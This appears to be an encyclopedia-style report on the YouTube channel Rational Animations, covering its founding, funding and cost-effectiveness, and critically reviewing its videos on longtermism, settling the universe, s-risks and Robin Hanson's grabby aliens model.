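# Rational Animations' videos on grabby aliens, s-risks and the long-term future

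## The channel and its videos about the far future

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that animates ideas from the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities. Some of its films explain an argument or a piece of research, and others retell a short story. Several are about the far future, covering how long humanity might last, why it has not met aliens, and how much suffering there could be in later centuries.

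The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason better and correct their own biases. It grew up around the website LessWrong and the essays that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posted there from the late 2000s. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around that project. Many people belong to both communities.

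Three other terms come up throughout the videos. The first, existential risk, is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count, even with billions of people alive. Some writers define the term by value instead. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) equates an existential catastrophe with a near-total loss of value this century.

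Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill defends it in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which one of the videos adapts.

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the tension between the vast number of stars and the absence of any sign of alien civilizations. Our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars, and many of them have planets. If even a small share of those planets produced a civilization that spread or sent out signals, astronomers might expect to have noticed one by now.

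### Founding and aims

The channel's head writer uses the pseudonym "Writer". In May 2021, Writer posted *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post describes a project that a couple had started that February. Writer's girlfriend did the animation and graphics, and Writer did everything else, including the scripts and, at first, the narration. The stated aim was to bring rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience through high-quality animation, and to organize fundraisers.

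The YouTube account is older. It already held clips from Writer's teenage years, including a working artificial neuron built in the video game Minecraft, and most of the channel's early audience came from those clips. One of them shows Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It is still the channel's most-viewed video, which distorts some of the statistics below.

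Writer did not want the channel to recruit for the forums. The introduction post has a section on "Eternal Septembers", an old internet term for an influx of newcomers that overwhelms a community's habits. Writer promised to credit authors without ever urging viewers to join LessWrong, and to stop linking to the forums if the channel grew big.

Commenters worried instead that a popular channel could spread a bad version of the ideas. One, michaelchen, liked the early videos on Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy, but thought the one about truth-seeking and embarrassment did not support its opening claim. The commenter also asked whether anyone else reviewed the scripts, and quoted a warning that broad outreach is hard to reverse.

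Writer has since said that scripts and storyboards go through multiple rounds of feedback. Writer made that remark while conceding a mistake about a mathematical theorem in a script by another author. Rational Animations also says that its 2022 video on MacAskill's book corrects some claims in an earlier video on longtermism.

### Where the scripts come from

The scripts arise in three ways, and the difference matters for anyone comparing a video with its source.

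Some of the videos are explainers that the channel writes in-house about other people's research. The main example is *Humanity was born way ahead of its time. The reason is grabby aliens.*, which presents a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Writer wrote the script and lists it among the channel's best explainers. The channel has to select and simplify when it writes an explainer, so it is responsible for any differences between the video and the research.

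The channel changes very little when it adapts stories. Writer described the adaptations of two Yudkowsky pieces, *Sorting Pebbles* and *The Power of Intelligence*, as exactly like the originals. For a third, *The Parable of the Dagger*, the team cut words such as "replied" and "said" and added a short scene at the end. It changed some passages in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with Yudkowsky's approval, mainly because the original referred to other articles. Writer discloses such changes in the LessWrong post that accompanies each video. The story relevant to this report is *The Goddess of Everything Else*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Writer chose when someone asked for a single video to start with.

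Other scripts come from outside writers. Matthew Barnett wrote most of Rational Animations' *Everything might change forever this century (or we’ll go extinct)* (2022), about the possibility that AI will cause explosive economic growth within decades. Allen Liu's script on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, won a contest the channel held.

The Forethought Foundation, which worked with MacAskill, requested a video to mark the launch of *What We Owe the Future* but did not write it. The foundation also gave the channel an advance copy of the book, and Rational Animations disclosed both facts with the script. The video's YouTube description, which also appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?*, opens with a link to buy the book and describes the channel as "happy to collaborate". The video is a sympathetic presentation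 of the book rather than an independent review.

| Video | Year | Script | Work adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first introduction to longtermism | 2021 | Writer | Arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom |
| *Humanity was born way ahead of its time. The reason is grabby aliens.* | 2021 | Writer | Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model |
| A sequel on grabby aliens | 2021 | Writer | The same model |
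| *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* | 2022 | Mostly Matthew Barnett | Essays on the "most important century" by Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker |
| *Can we make the future a million years from now go better?* | 2022 | In-house | William MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* |
| *The Goddess of Everything Else* | 2023 | Scott Alexander | Alexander's short story of the same name |
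| *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction* | 2024 | Allen Liu | Research on s-risks |

In its first years, the channel picked topics with what Writer called "a big spreadsheet". The spreadsheet listed guesses of each topic's impact, popularity and, for material by other people, ease of adaptation. Nothing suggests that the team later checked these guesses against results. The three measures help to explain the list above, since a finished short story is easy to adapt and aliens are a popular subject.

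In November 2022, Writer also asked readers to name the goal they had in mind and then the videos that would best serve it (*What videos should Rational Animations make?*, Writer, 2022). One reader asked the channel to fairly represent negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and assumed that Writer held the opposite view. The s-risks video, a year and a half later, came closer to addressing that concern than any of the channel's earlier videos.

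### Size and funding

The couple's project has become a mid-sized studio. By April 2025 the channel had 351,000 subscribers, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats*, and described itself as a remote team of about 40 people. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* listed 470,000 subscribers, 118 uploads and 34.2 million total views on 17 August 2026.

That is an average of about 290,000 views per upload, or about 245,000 without the old Game of Life clip, which accounts for 5.5 million of the total.

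Grants pay for most of this. The first came in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Writer spent it on equipment and six months' salary for the animator, and on a new narrator. The largest funder since then has been Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with close ties to effective altruism. It recommended two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021 and added $1 million in May 2023.

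The amount of the next grant, a two-year award from February 2024, is less clear. Open Philanthropy put it at €2.74 million (about $2.98 million). Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, lists half that amount in *Rational Animations* (2024), €1.37 million (about $1.5 million), with a note that the amount changed in January 2025. The lower figure is therefore probably the current one. The channel also earns some money by selling animation and writing services to outside clients, from storyboards to whole productions.

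The best estimate of the channel's overall cost is $4,395,132, from Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They first added up the public grants they could find, including $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. They corrected the total after the channel told them it had received more.

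### What the money bought

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a common unit for comparing channels that discuss AI safety. They estimated the minutes watched by multiplying each video's views by its length and by the average share of a video that people watch. For creators who did not send their own data, they set that share at 33%. They then adjusted the minutes using their own ratings of how influential the audience is, how well the message comes across, and how far they agree with the message. Finally, they divided the result by cost, including the cost of unpaid working time.

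Rational Animations ranked eighth in minutes watched per dollar, both before and after the quality adjustments. Abramovitch attributed this to the channel having spent more than all the others combined, and added that this was not necessarily bad. Michael Dickens, a commenter who reworked the spreadsheet, found that the channel got about 5 views per dollar, ninth of ten channels.

OutlierKit puts the average length of recent uploads at just under 12 minutes. If viewers watch a third of each video, the 5 views that a dollar buys come to about 20 minutes, so a minute watched costs around 5 cents and an hour around $3. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It mixes data from two different years, and the views probably include the Game of Life clip, which cost the donors nothing.

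Even so, it allows some comparisons. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that paying YouTube to promote existing videos buys about 8 minutes per dollar, less than half as much. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, has done far better with its newer channel, AI in Context. It reported costs of $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched for the channel's first two long films, including staff time. Those films greatly exceeded the organisation's expectations, so they may not be typical.

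Commenters disputed the ranking. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to the audience ratings. Rational Animations got a 4 and Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has also narrated for Rational Animations, got a 12. Trazzi thought people name Miles first because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and appears on camera. Jeff Kaufman doubted that the value of a video grows in proportion to its length. A commenter called lilly made what seems the most basic objection, that a minute watched matters only if the viewer goes on to do something.

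Trazzi reported, from conversations with staff at the campaign group ControlAI, that a small channel's video urging viewers to email their representatives produced many more emails than ControlAI's collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations. The small channel had built its whole video around the request. A film about alien civilizations has no such request, so neither emails nor minutes watched measure its effect well. The ranking also pools everything on the channel, so it gives no separate result for the far-future videos.

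### The move towards AI

The channel began to shift towards AI in 2022 with its video on explosive growth, and by around 2023 Writer was working from a list of AI safety topics to prioritize. By April 2025 the channel's description, as vidIQ recorded it, named AI safety and alignment as its particular focus, and nearly all the recent videos Writer has posted are about AI. Most of the far-future videos therefore date from the channel's first two years. The two later ones, the Goddess story and the s-risks video, came out when the channel was already turning to AI.

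## The case for the long-term future: the longtermism and effective altruism videos

MacAskill breaks the case for longtermism into three premises: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. The channel spread these over several videos. Its first longtermism video, from 2021, is mainly about how many future people there could be. "How to take over the universe", from October 2022, explains how humanity might spread far enough for there to be that many people. The August 2022 video on MacAskill's book is about whether people today can improve the lives of future people.

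None of the videos argues at length that future people matter. The 2021 script assumes this and mentions a rival view near the end, and the August 2022 script states it without elaborating.

### Lives lost per second

The 2021 video, which Robert Miles narrated, opens with "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Writer simplified its thesis to the claim that, in a wide class of decisions, the best action is the one with the best effects on the far future. The rest of the script discusses which actions those are, following an older paper.

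*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so if each life lasts a century, about 30 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay. Bostrom's own estimate is over ten trillion. The video's figure is 100 trillion, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

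Bostrom also gives a far larger estimate that counts people who exist as computer simulations. A star could power about 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10^17. That gives 10^25 minds per star and a loss of about 10^29 lives per second. Writer included simulated people in an early draft of the script but removed them.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Suppose a mature civilization produces value at a steady rate for T years. Delaying it by d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, while raising the chance of getting there by p adds a fraction p. The two balance when d = pT. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gives. People could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only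 years or decades. Bostrom therefore says that the practical rule for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible is "Minimize existential risk!"

The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which a later section takes up.

### What viewers objected to

Writer posted the script on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where readers found several problems. The clearest error was giving the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as a 16% chance of human extinction. Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, a category that includes more than extinction. Writer's first correction added the time limit but still said "extinction", which another reader had to correct.

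One reader had to pause the video to work out where the 10 million years came from, and eventually reconstructed the assumptions given above. They also objected that everything else depended on whether humanity could spread across the stars, yet Writer had left that question for "another video".

Others disliked the huge numbers. One reader had discussed longtermism with dozens of people, a few of whom rolled their eyes at all the zeros. The reader thought a more modest number would make the same point and persuade more people. Writer answered that the channel's audience likes technology and that on YouTube it helps to be as interesting as possible.

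A commenter on LessWrong objected that the phrase "lives lost" applies the feeling people have about deaths to people who will never exist. The commenter asked whether anyone mourns the millions of lives lost to vasectomy. Bostrom is more careful and writes of "potential" lives throughout, but the script leaves out the word "potential".

### Settling the reachable universe

"How to take over the universe" is the other video that Writer had promised. It follows *Eternity in six hours*, a paper by two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using little energy by cosmic standards. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out designs that known physics allows but that nobody can build yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature,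 and that machines will be able to do any task.

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, made with material from Mercury. Half the planet's mass is about 1.65 × 10^23 kg. Spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, which has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres, that gives 3.92 kg of mirror per square metre. This is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, far thicker than a mirror has to be.

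Dismantling Mercury starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors within five years. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power and that a tenth of that goes into lifting material. Because the growth is exponential, the process takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

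Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself and build other things from whatever it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into an oak. A launcher in space, such as a long barrel of electromagnets, fires the probe, so the probe needs fuel only for braking, but that fuel still makes up nearly all of its weight.

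| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies reached | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title are therefore the slowest of these cases and already allow for losses in the collectors and the launcher, but they depend on the tiny replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious 1980 design, the same launches would take between 938 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output. The script mentions only "hundreds of years".

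Viewers challenged both assumptions. One pointed out that nobody will be making neutron stars or black holes any time soon. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but the plan needs only self-copying machines and artificial intelligence. Living cells and brains show that nature can produce self-copying and intelligence.

The assumption about automation is shakier. The same viewer expected coordination problems to grow exponentially with the number of machines. Another replied that birds in a flock coordinate by watching their neighbours, and was told that flocks sometimes fly into the ground. A third viewer calculated that taking Mercury apart within about a year would mean removing a thousand tonnes of rock per hour from every square metre. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, the rate would still be around a hundred tonnes.

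Heat is a bigger problem. One viewer argued that the power arriving at Mercury would melt the equipment, and that concentrating sunlight so strongly would break the second law of thermodynamics. One of the paper's authors replied to the thermodynamics point that the collectors would first turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves, which gets around the limit on focusing light with mirrors. The melting is harder to avoid. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that if all the Sun's power went into Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin. The digging would hit its heat limit after about two decades, and the rest would take decades to millennia longer than planned.

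The same author now prefers much lighter foil collectors, which would require only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury alone. In any case, a few thousand extra years hardly matter to a project that lasts billions. Armstrong and Sandberg are more worried about braking rockets and intergalactic dust. A speck of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds, and the number of spare probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise the number of antimatter probes needed per galaxy from 40 to hundreds of trillions.

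The video ends with a call to get started, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach and aliens might take others. This argument for speed fits badly with the 2021 video. If Bostrom is right, humanity should accept losing some galaxies for even a slightly better chance of surviving.

### Whether anyone can steer the future

In the most-liked comment under the 2021 video, a viewer objected that the world is too chaotic for anyone to know what an action will do in a million years. Rational Animations called this objection reasonable in the August 2022 video and corrected its earlier claim, saying that the size of the future creates a responsibility towards it only if people today can also affect it predictably. The video also gives a more modest estimate of the future's size that doesn't depend on space travel. If humanity lasts a million years, like a typical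 mammal species, future people will outnumber those alive now by a thousand to one.

The script gives three arguments that such influence is possible, all from MacAskill's book. One is that people have managed it before. Thucydides wrote his history of the Peloponnesian War to last forever, and people still read it. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be invested and paid out over two centuries. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

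These examples are weaker than they look. They are all successes, and nobody can count the writers who hoped to be remembered forever and left no trace. Shakespeare, another of the examples, promised in a sonnet to preserve a young man's memory, but scholars still disagree about who the man was. One of Franklin's two identical gifts also ended up worth more than twice as much as the other after only 200 years.

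A better argument is that some actions look good in almost any future. MacAskill's example is replacing fossil fuels with clean energy. Air pollution causes about 3.6 million early deaths a year, so the policy starts saving lives immediately. It also leaves coal and oil in the ground for the survivors of a global collapse, who could use them to rebuild industry.

The remaining argument is that we live at an unusual time. If the economy kept growing by 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would become 10^86 times larger, far more than the atoms within reach could support, so growth must slow down. People can also communicate across the whole of humanity now, but they will lose that ability if their descendants settle distant galaxies. MacAskill compares civilization to a ball rolling over rugged ground, where a small push can decide which valley it comes to rest in. This is a reason to think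 our actions matter a great deal, but a push in the wrong direction would matter just as much, so the argument does little to answer the worry about predictability.

The channel's earlier video on the "most important century" supports this last argument with its case for explosive growth driven by AI. When a viewer asked what would change if this were only the 17th most important century, another replied that the ranking affects whether to spend charitable money now or invest it for later.

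### Ending extreme poverty

The channel's video on extreme poverty belongs to the other side of effective altruism and doesn't depend on any of the three premises. Liu and Writer made it with help from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and lets them spend it as they like. Up to 685 million people were living on less than $2.15 a day at the end of 2022. Lifting all of them above that line would cost about $100 billion a year if every dollar went where it was needed. Because finding and reaching the right people is hard, GiveDirectly roughly estimates that the first year would cost $200 to $300 billion, which is less than a five-hundredth of the world economy.

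The evidence that cash helps is good. A 2016 review found that recipients usually ate a more varied diet and saw doctors more often, and that adults worked about as much as before. A 2022 study found that each $1,000 given produced $2,500 of economic activity, and that prices rose by only 0.1%.

Liu and Writer go further and suggest that the cost would fall every year as local economies grew. An economics student objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that GiveDirectly had presented no strong evidence for a fast and significant fall. One of the script's own examples supports the student. A one-off payment of $380 in Uganda still had positive economic effects after four years, but researchers found no significant effect on income after nine. A reader of Liu and Writer's LessWrong post asked how cash compares with investing in developing markets, which the script does not discuss.

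The video came with a fundraiser for GiveDirectly on its YouTube page, with a goal of $100,000 by the end of the year. The post announcing the fundraiser went up at the start, so it doesn't include the final sum.

### The main objections to longtermism

Critics often say that longtermism lets tiny probabilities of huge benefits outweigh everything else. If Bostrom's population of 10^23 people lasted a billion years, with one generation per century, there would be 10^30 lives in total. A donation that raised the chance of this future by one in 10^20 would be worth 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Anyone who simply multiplies probability by value should prefer that donation to saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many think it shows that something is wrong with choosing this way.

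A viewer of the 2021 video gave the usual reply that the probabilities might not be tiny. If Ord's estimate of one in six is even roughly right, governments could probably reduce the risk by a noticeable amount. The reply is weaker for a single donor, whose contribution may well be minute. But a rule of ignoring small chances also has problems, because someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore a thousand such risks that together come to about one in a thousand.

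The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the benefit instead. Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity will last about a billion years if it gets through the present dangers. But if every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and each century humanity survives has value v, then surviving this century is worth v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v and so on, which adds up to v/r. At Ord's one in six, that is only six centuries' worth of value, so one percentage point of extra safety is worth about six years rather than 10 million. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth r × v/r = v, a single century's value, however high the risk.

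Longtermists can reply that the risk will fall. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a nearby supernova could destroy a civilization around a few stars, and that spreading out protects against this. It would protect less well against dangers that travel with the settlers. Thorstad's argument does not refute longtermism, but it shows that the case for longtermism needs more than a high risk today. It also needs a good reason to expect far lower risk later, and the videos hardly give one.

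MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse challenge Bostrom's focus on survival in a different way in the *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in 2025. They argue that humanity could survive and still easily miss most of the value it might have achieved. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only a tenth of what it could, the expected value of the future is 8% of the maximum. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while fixing everything else would raise it to 80%. One viewer complained in 2021 that the script left out this kind of improvement.

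However, it is harder to know how to improve a surviving civilization than how to keep one alive, because the effects are harder to predict. Even the benefits of clean energy are less certain than the August 2022 video makes them seem. Clean energy is appealing partly because it speeds up technology, but faster progress might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Greaves and MacAskill respond to the problem of prediction by looking for states that last once the world has entered them, and extinction is the obvious example. Nobody can predict what people will be doing in a million years, but if humanity dies out this century, there will be no people then. The difficulty of prediction is therefore a much weaker objection to preventing extinction than to most other attempts to shape the distant future.

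The remaining objection is that people who might never exist have no claim on us. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom considers what follows if this is right. Extinction would still take about 40 years from each person alive, which makes it a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, but no longer the only thing that matters. If some people alive today might live to enjoy a settled universe, they also have a reason to want technology quickly, before they die of old age. Safety and speed then have to be balanced. In the 2021 script, this became a claim that the two have "a similar impact", which does not follow because, as one viewer pointed out, impact also depends on how easy each is to influence and how many people are already working on it.

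The person-affecting view also has an awkward consequence. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it leads to entirely different people. If we buried nuclear waste carelessly and it leaked in 300 years, the victims could not complain that we had made them worse off, since with a more careful policy they would never have been born. Most people would say we should still bury the waste properly. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that, on the person-affecting view, effects on which future people exist give us no general moral reason to act.

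## Why humanity looks early: the grabby aliens videos

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching billions of galaxies works only if nobody else gets to them first. Two Rational Animations videos from 2021 argue that other civilizations will probably reach many of them first. Both videos follow *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In the paper, "grabby" civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they hold, last long and prevent others from arising there. Nobody has seen one. The argument that they exist starts from humanity's appearance 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which is surprisingly early by the paper's calculation.

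### Hard steps

The calculation uses a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) explains the coincidence Carter had noticed. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce intelligent life on Earth, and the brightening Sun will make complex life here impossible in perhaps less than another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated processes, so the time evolution needs should usually be either much shorter or much longer than the time a star allows. If it were much shorter, humans would have appeared early in Earth's history. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so that most suitable planets run out of time and Earth was a lucky exception.

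On this view, life had to get through several hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter defined these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". Candidates include the first self-copying molecules, complex cells and multicellular life.

Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average. The chance that it happens within a much shorter time T is roughly proportional to T, so doubling the time doubles the chance. If n such steps must happen one after another, the chance of finishing them all grows as T^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. Biologists use the same model for cancer, which typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, each unlikely within a lifetime.

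The model also predicts how the steps are spaced. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the dates of the steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1), however difficult each step was. The last gap is the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years long, of which 1.1 billion remain. The window would hold 4.9 gaps of that length, which implies 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and the window would hold 13.5 gaps of that length, which implies 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle estimate and three to twelve as the plausible range. That range is reasonable, though two gaps are not much evidence. If the dates fall at random, six or seven steps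 fit both gaps best, and three or twelve fit them more than half as well.

Both videos describe the two periods as possible hard steps. This confused a reader of the first script, who pointed out that the Sun's ageing has nothing to do with evolution. The reader was right that the remaining 1.1 billion years are not a step. They matter only because the leftover time in the model has the same average length as the other gaps.

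### Why humans look early

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. If small, long-lived stars can have planets that stay habitable for that long, nearly all advanced life should appear around them, up to trillions of years from now.

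According to the paper's abstract, more than 99% of advanced life will appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. This claim is stronger than the paper's own results. With six hard steps and planets habitable for at most 10 billion years, humanity is in roughly the first tenth of all civilizations, which is not much of a coincidence. Humanity's early arrival is a serious puzzle only if planets can stay habitable for much longer than Earth.

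Many astronomers doubt that planets of small stars are suitable for life. A planet close enough to such a star to be warm may always keep the same side towards it, suffer flares and lose its atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that these doubts assume life has to develop as it did on Earth, and that ocean worlds would escape most of the problems. A commenter on later work raised the separate concern that planets of dim stars may support less life at any one time. In a formula of Hanson's, the amount of biological activity is raised to the same power as the time available, so a planet that lasts ten times as long with a tenth of the activity would have no advantage.

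Rational Animations says the model stems from "a very precise observation", that humanity looks early. However, we observe only the date at which humanity appeared, and whether that date is early depends on assumptions about the number of hard steps, the habitability of small stars and whom we compare ourselves with. Critics have questioned all three.

### How grabby civilizations set a deadline

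The calculation above assumes that one civilization has no effect on whether others arise later. Hanson and colleagues drop this assumption. If some civilizations spread and fill the universe, they will already occupy the planets that might otherwise have produced life a trillion years from now. Only early civilizations can then find themselves in an empty universe, so it is no surprise that we are early. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe conditions that allow us to exist.

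This works even if only a few civilizations expand. On Earth, selection has often favoured whatever spreads into empty territory, and a single expanding civilization could affect millions of galaxies.

The model has three parameters. One is the power n, which comes from the number of hard steps. Another is the rate at which grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate this rate to within about a factor of two by treating today's date as a random pick from the dates on which such civilizations begin. If they were far more common, most would have begun long before now, and if they were far rarer, most would begin long after.

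The paper uses our date even though humanity might never expand. It compares this to someone on a strange planet judging its gravity by how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

The third number is the speed of expansion, and the evidence for it is that we see no aliens. In the model, other grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe when an average one begins, and most of the regions we could see would look larger than the full moon. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If it spreads at 10% of light speed, its light reaches us 9 billion years before it does. At 90%, the gap is only about 110 million years. Fast aliens are therefore hard to see, because they have already taken most of the places from which they would be visible.

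Rational Animations gives an example with eight hard steps, in which an empty sky is about a hundred times as likely if aliens spread at 70% of light speed as if they spread at 10%. The paper concludes that they spread at more than half the speed of light, a speed Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach.

All this assumes we would notice a region aliens had changed. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, expects advanced civilizations to spread through small robotic probes that are hard to detect. If so, we can infer little from the empty sky about how fast they expand. The deadline could still exist, as long as we would notice if aliens had already taken our own part of space.

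### What the model predicts

| Prediction | Second video, without the extreme cases | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the universe already taken | About 30% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| Galaxies per civilization | 1,000 to 1 billion | 100,000 to 30 million |
| Time until we meet another one | 100 million to 10 billion years | 200 million to 2 billion years |

The two sets of figures are compatible. The video's ranges cover more possible numbers of hard steps and more of the lucky and unlucky cases. The paper's ranges are closer to the middle half of outcomes in two examples. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of meeting times runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. Even if the model is right, the true figure could easily lie outside the paper's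 range.

The galaxies are also smaller than most viewers would imagine. Hanson and colleagues count every cluster of more than a million stars as a galaxy, so the average galaxy has about 100 million stars and the Milky Way is equivalent to a thousand average galaxies. The lower figure of 100,000 galaxies therefore means about 10^13 stars, which matches Bostrom's estimate for the Virgo Supercluster. That would still give humanity an enormous future, though a far smaller one than if it had the reachable universe to itself.

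### Why a message would be bad news

Most civilizations may never become grabby. The paper calls these quiet, and uses R for the number of civilizations that arise for each one that becomes grabby, so the average chance of becoming grabby is 1/R. The model already fixes the number of grabby civilizations, so if quiet ones are common, R must be large and our own chance of expanding must be small. Many of the ways a civilization can fail to expand involve extinction or permanent collapse, which is why Rational Animations says that hearing from aliens would be very bad news.

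With six hard steps and expansion at the speed of light, the ratio R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. The video and the paper both give this figure. For a civilization that is active now, the video gives a ratio of over a million, but the final paper gives over ten million, assuming that a quiet civilization lasts a million years. The video may have used a figure from an earlier draft of the paper.

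Slower expansion reduces the conflict. By the paper's scaling rules, the two thresholds fall to about 1,250 and 2.5 million if civilizations expand at half the speed of light, but both are still far above what optimists believe. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance of becoming grabby. If that chance is typical of civilizations, we are almost certainly alone in the galaxy.

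The news would be less bad if most quiet civilizations chose to stay quiet. A message from a peaceful society that had lasted a million years without expanding would suggest that R is high, but also that survival is possible.

### Is humanity a random draw?

The first video was a success. Hanson's endorsement on Twitter brought it many views, and LessWrong added the script to its recommended posts. One reader had tried several times to understand the model from Hanson's blog but understood it only after watching the video. The sequel is more technical and caused less discussion. Its script received one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with seven for the first.

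The most serious criticism came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He called the first video lovely and faithful to the paper, but voted against including it in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2021 because the paper seemed deeply flawed to him. The model treats humanity as a random draw from all civilizations in history. Byrnes objected that no such draw took place, since nobody was a soul waiting for a civilization. He thought "I could have been born in another galaxy" made as little sense as "I could have been a rock". The choice of reference class, the set from which we imagine the draw, also seemed arbitrary to him, because humanity is no longer early if the class includes only civilizations from the first 14 billion years.

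Another commenter replied that ordinary predictions need reference classes too. To estimate your chance of dying this year, for example, you have to compare yourself with some group of people. Byrnes answered that we can at least imagine running the year again with different luck, but we cannot rerun the universe and have the same person turn up as an alien.

Byrnes also thought the model conflicts with the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Roughly 50 billion people have been born so far. If there is a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5%, there is a 95% chance that fewer than a trillion people will ever live, a total that rules out settling galaxies. Hanson rejects this argument but uses a very similar one about civilizations.

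A grabby civilization as populous as Bostrom's settled supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. The 50 billion people born so far would equal one two-trillionth of a single later generation. Grabby aliens make our civilization's early date less surprising, but if they consist of individuals like us, they also make it far more surprising to be an individual living before the expansion.

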